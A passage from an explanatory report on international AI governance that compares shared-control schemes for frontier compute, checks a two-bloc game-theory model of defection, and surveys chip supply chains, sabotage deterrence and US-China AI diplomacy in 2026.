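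| Limit each state's total data-centre computing | Inspectors must track chips closely |
| Limit how well models may score on capability tests | Developers must be unable to cheat, and a state with more chips can still run more copies |
| Share the leading models | Automatic enforcement probably needs a trusted third party |
| Give each bloc a veto | A bloc can block harmless work |
| Put all frontier development in one joint project | Leading states must give up their own programmes |
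| Limit the size of armed forces | AI may bring military advantages without new equipment |

The five-state cluster combines a veto with a joint project. It could also use model sharing to address the fear that A will stop serving its partners. Aarne and Petrie suggest that A could send a model to locked chips in other countries in such a way that A could not later withdraw it and the recipients could not extract it. The recipients could then use the model privately. However, if no licence were needed, each could also use it without the others' consent.

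A sovereignty guarantee could be a promise not to develop technology that undermines nuclear deterrents. The United States and the Soviet Union made a narrow promise of this kind in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, but the United States withdrew in 2002. A promise about weapons that nobody has yet imagined would be much harder to check, because inspectors would have to watch a country's entire research system. The guarantee would also protect only countries that have nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally.

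A broader version would ban powerful non-nuclear weapons meant for attack. Guarantee processors might confirm that a drone's AI had learned to refuse offensive missions, though Aarne and Petrie call this one of the most speculative ideas in their report.

Leading states would much prefer guaranteeing other states' sovereignty to sharing control of compute, because they could keep most of the benefits of being ahead. Other states have good reason to refuse such a guarantee. By the time an unforeseen weapon appeared, they would have lost most of the economic and military leverage they could have used to object. A veto over a known cluster is also easier to verify than a promise about future inventions.

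### A model with two blocs

Aarne and Petrie use a simple mathematical model to examine whether states would keep an agreement. In the model, two blocs each choose to cooperate or defect, which means secretly breaking the rules to get ahead. If one bloc discovers the other has defected, it abandons the rules too, and both race until one wins or a catastrophe harms both.

| Outcome | Value to a bloc |
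|---|---|
| Both blocs keep the agreement | 1 |
| The bloc wins the race | W |
| The bloc loses the race | 0 |
| The race ends in catastrophe | 0 |

If p is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and q is the first defector's chance of winning if it doesn't, cooperation is the better choice when

W × (1 − p) × q < 1

Aarne and Petrie assume that winning is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the present balance (W = 1.5). This is a compromise between indifference to further gains, which would make W about 1, and valuing every extra resource equally, which would put W between 2 and 10. They set p at 10%, loosely based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They use a higher figure because an uncontrolled race would be more dangerous than a coordinated one and could also lead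 to lesser catastrophes, such as a war between great powers.

They conclude that a 10% risk could be enough to keep both blocs in the agreement even if the first defector has a 75% chance of winning. But the arithmetic gives

1.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 1.0125

so defection is slightly better. Their appendix has the correct limit, which is that q must be below about 74%. With q at 75%, the risk of catastrophe would have to be above 11.1%.

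That discrepancy is tiny, but changing the assumptions has a much larger effect. The next table shows how high the risk of catastrophe must be for cooperation to be the better choice.

| Value of winning (W) | First defector wins 50% | 60% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Any risk | Any risk | Any risk | 7% |
| 1.5 | Any risk | Any risk | 11% | 26% |
| 2 | Any risk above zero | 17% | 33% | 44% |
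| 3 | 33% | 44% | 56% | 63% |

Aarne and Petrie also state that cooperation is stable for any value of q if p is greater than 1/W. The correct condition is p greater than 1 − 1/W. The two conditions are the same when W is 2, but when W is 3, the printed condition puts the required risk at 33% instead of 67%.

The value of defection also depends on the values assigned to losing and to catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie concede that a state would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI, yet their model gives both outcomes a value of zero. If losing is worth 0.2 and nothing else changes, defection in their example is worth 1.06. If losing stays at zero but catastrophe is worth −1, defection is worth 0.91. Believing that catastrophe is worse than defeat can therefore make defection more or less attractive, depending on how each compares with the status quo.

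Trust matters as well, because cooperation is worth 1 only if the other bloc also cooperates. If q is 60%, defecting first is worth 0.81 and defecting second is worth 0.54, so a bloc should cooperate unless it thinks its rival is more than about 41% likely to defect first. If q is 74%, believing that chance is just 1% is enough to make defection the better choice. States therefore need evidence that their partners are complying, even when nobody has broken the rules.

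### Paying the leader to join

The same calculation applies to joining, except that one bloc may start far ahead. Aarne and Petrie say that a leader with an 80% chance of winning might still join, but with the other numbers they use, staying out is worth 1.08 to the leader, more than joining, so the leader would need some concession to join.

The weaker bloc could make a concession to the leader and still gain from an agreement. It can expect only 0.27 outside the agreement, while an equal agreement gives each bloc 1. If it could transfer 0.1 to the leader, for example through extra votes or a larger share of the computing, the leader would have 1.1 and the weaker bloc 0.9, and both would be better off than in a race. If winning were worth 3 and the risk stayed at 10%, no such deal would be possible, because the race would be worth 2.7 to the two blocs together and the agreement only 2.

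Divided custody among the five states would work mainly by lowering q, because after a breach A would hold only a fifth of the chips and part of the weights. A large private cluster would raise q again.

### A lock or inspections alone

States could verify compliance through inspections and attestations, or they could make the chips enforce the rules. Aarne and Petrie think verification alone would probably be more stable, provided it addressed the dangers as long as nobody cheated.

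Their reason is that if state A secretly finds a way around the lock, it can train whatever it likes while the lock still restricts its partners' chips. The partners may need months to free their own chips after they discover the breach. With verification but no lock, they can respond at once, which keeps q close to 50%.

With the model's other values, defection is worth 0.74 if fast detection limits q to 55%, and 1.22 if a broken lock raises q to 90%. A working lock prevents the breach, so how locks compare with fast detection depends on how likely a secret break is. Opening chips one at a time would free them slowly, but a software flaw could free thousands at once.

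A voting rule that requires only three or four signatures reduces this danger, because A alone cannot then stop its partners' chips by refusing to sign.

Verification alone leaves every state with a large stock of unrestricted chips, which they can all turn to forbidden work immediately if the agreement collapses. A lock would slow this, since a state that wanted to leave lawfully would first have to build up a supply of unlocked chips.

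Aarne and Petrie also argue that a lock would be more stable if a state could do catastrophic damage or gain a decisive advantage within hours, because detection would come too late. They did not consider such a scenario plausible in April 2025, but their argument is about AI development in general, and a government could use a finished model immediately. The five states could reasonably rely on inspections for ordinary training and require locks wherever complete weights are present.

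A small breach need not end the agreement. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the offender could temporarily accept more intrusive inspections to rebuild trust. If some chips went missing, the partners could refuse to license them, so that an accidental loss would not leave anyone with a secret working cluster.

### Responses to a breach, from days to years

If A's breach is serious, its partners could respond in several ways. The times in the table are rough and are measured from the decision to act.

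| Response | When it takes effect | What A could still use |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse operating licences | Within about six days, with Petrie's sample licence | Unlocked chips |
| Cut off models and rented computing abroad | Minutes to days | Models and chips already in A |
| Withhold updates, parts and engineers | Weeks to years | Equipment that still works |
| Impose trade sanctions | Months to years | Whatever A can make or smuggle |
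| Withhold new chips | Years | Its existing chips |
| Sabotage or attack the site | Hours to weeks | Hidden chips and copied weights |

Refusing licences is the only response in the table that can quickly stop chips on A's territory without force. Partners can cut off models even faster, but only if the models run outside A.

The American rule of 16 November 2026 on foreign data centres can also affect chips that are already installed, but only if the data centres' owners obey it. An owner needs a new American authorisation if its data centre starts to give a Chinese company more computing than the rule allows (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

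The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes enforcement that would escalate from sanctions to cyber operations and finally to seizing or disabling hardware. Inspectors could demand access within 24 hours if there were credible signs of a breach. The agreement's technical body could tighten training limits immediately, for up to 30 days unless the governing council objected.

The team cites North Korea and Iran as precedents for putting pressure on countries that seek dangerous technology. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions, which shows the risk of relying on economic pressure alone. Iran's opponents repeatedly sabotaged its nuclear programme, which had to operate for years before it could produce a weapon. A government with a stolen model could use it without such a delay, so its opponents would not have years to intervene.

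### Who can withhold chips

No country has a complete supply chain for frontier chips. The MIRI team, which advocates using this dependence as leverage, identifies four steps in the chain that a few firms dominate.

| Step | Main companies and their home countries | What stops if they withhold supply |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia and other American companies | New designs and software support |
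| Manufacturing | TSMC, Taiwan | New processors |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the smallest circuits | ASML, the Netherlands | New advanced factories |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea; Micron, United States | Finished AI chips, once stocks run out |

Even the United States depends on Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which could together seriously damage its future chip supply if it seized its part of a joint cluster. But Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military support, and ASML needs American components, so they probably would not act. The United States also has a TSMC factory in Arizona. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could preserve this mutual dependence by arranging production so that no country or bloc could make the chips alone.

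China is trying to replace every foreign step in the chip supply chain. Bessent told CNBC that China was "probably many years behind", but also that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips that Washington allows them to buy because they were developing their own. He has a political interest in describing the controls as a success. Still, a buyer has good reason to look for another supplier if it expects its current one to cut it off.

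Withholding new chips from A works slowly because its existing ones keep running. Suppose that each year a tenth of A's working chips fail permanently and better algorithms triple what the remaining chips can do. After three years, A would have 73% of its chips, but they could do about 20 times as much as the whole site can today. Its partners, who could keep buying chips, would probably be much further ahead by then, but A could still build a dangerous model.

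### Sabotage as a deterrent

The quickest way to stop unlocked chips is to damage them or cut off their power. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which rivals could begin with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres.

In the two-bloc model, a threat of sabotage lowers the defector's chance of success. With the original figures, a 20% chance that sabotage would end A's project reduces the value of defection from 1.01 to 0.81. The threat can deter A even if the sabotage would probably fail.

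The comparison with nuclear deterrence is partly misleading because a nuclear power can threaten to retaliate after an attack, while a state that wants to stop an AI project has to act before the project succeeds. The state must know that the project exists, judge how close it is to success, and be willing to attack first. Waiting for certainty may take too long, but a state that acts on weak evidence may start a war over a harmless training run.

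The MIRI Technical Governance Team also objects that states with their own chips, if unsure whether they can stop a forbidden project, may leave the agreement and join the race rather than try to stop it. The threat of sabotage would then deter the first offender less than it does in the model.

A joint cluster would make sabotage easier to plan but also less necessary, since a state could refuse a licence instead of attacking the cluster. Negotiation could reverse a refusal, whereas a bombing might leave nothing to negotiate for.

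### Diplomacy between the United States and China

The United States and China began a formal dialogue about AI in September 2026. Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first exchange, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. The exchange took place during trade talks, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called it "candid, in-depth and constructive".

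Expectations for the presidents' meeting in Washington that month were low. On 24 September, President Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The two governments then said they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits but give neither side control over the other's computing.

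In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods would help key-holders, who need to agree on what counts as evidence of danger. But each government would still decide for itself how to respond to the results.

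Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to require human involvement in any major military action that uses AI. No written statement from the talks contained this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Without monitoring, the agreement is a statement of intent, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

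The incident channel still lacked detailed rules when Trump and Xi met, according to the Brazilian report *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* in Veja. The governments had scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, and the two presidents planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Who supports shared control

Trump has rejected international limits in broad terms. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). After the visit, he told NBC that he and Xi thought minimal safeguards were a good thing but had not defined them (HuffPost Greece). Letting foreign governments stop an American cluster would go far beyond the minimal safeguards he described.

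Xi speaks more favourably of cooperation. In July he said no country should develop AI as a "solo performance", and he later proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies. These proposals would give other countries more access to AI, which addresses one of their reasons for wanting a veto, but Beijing could still use its own clusters without foreign consent.

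Among middle powers, the French and British plan for joint training would leave each centre in control of its own machines. The proposal for a bridge-power partnership comes from researchers, not from the governments that would have to join.

Some of the pressure for restraint comes from inside the industry. On 22 November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay warning that people might not be able to keep control of systems far more capable than themselves. According to VOA, he urged researchers to depart from the "default path". A company could do so without giving any government a key.

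Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. Aarne and Petrie think major governments are unlikely to adopt anything like their system unless convinced that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons. In their model, a leader that values winning at 2, expects to win 70% of the time and sees a 5% risk of catastrophe would get 1.33 from a race. It would join an equal agreement without concessions only if it believed the risk was at least 29%.
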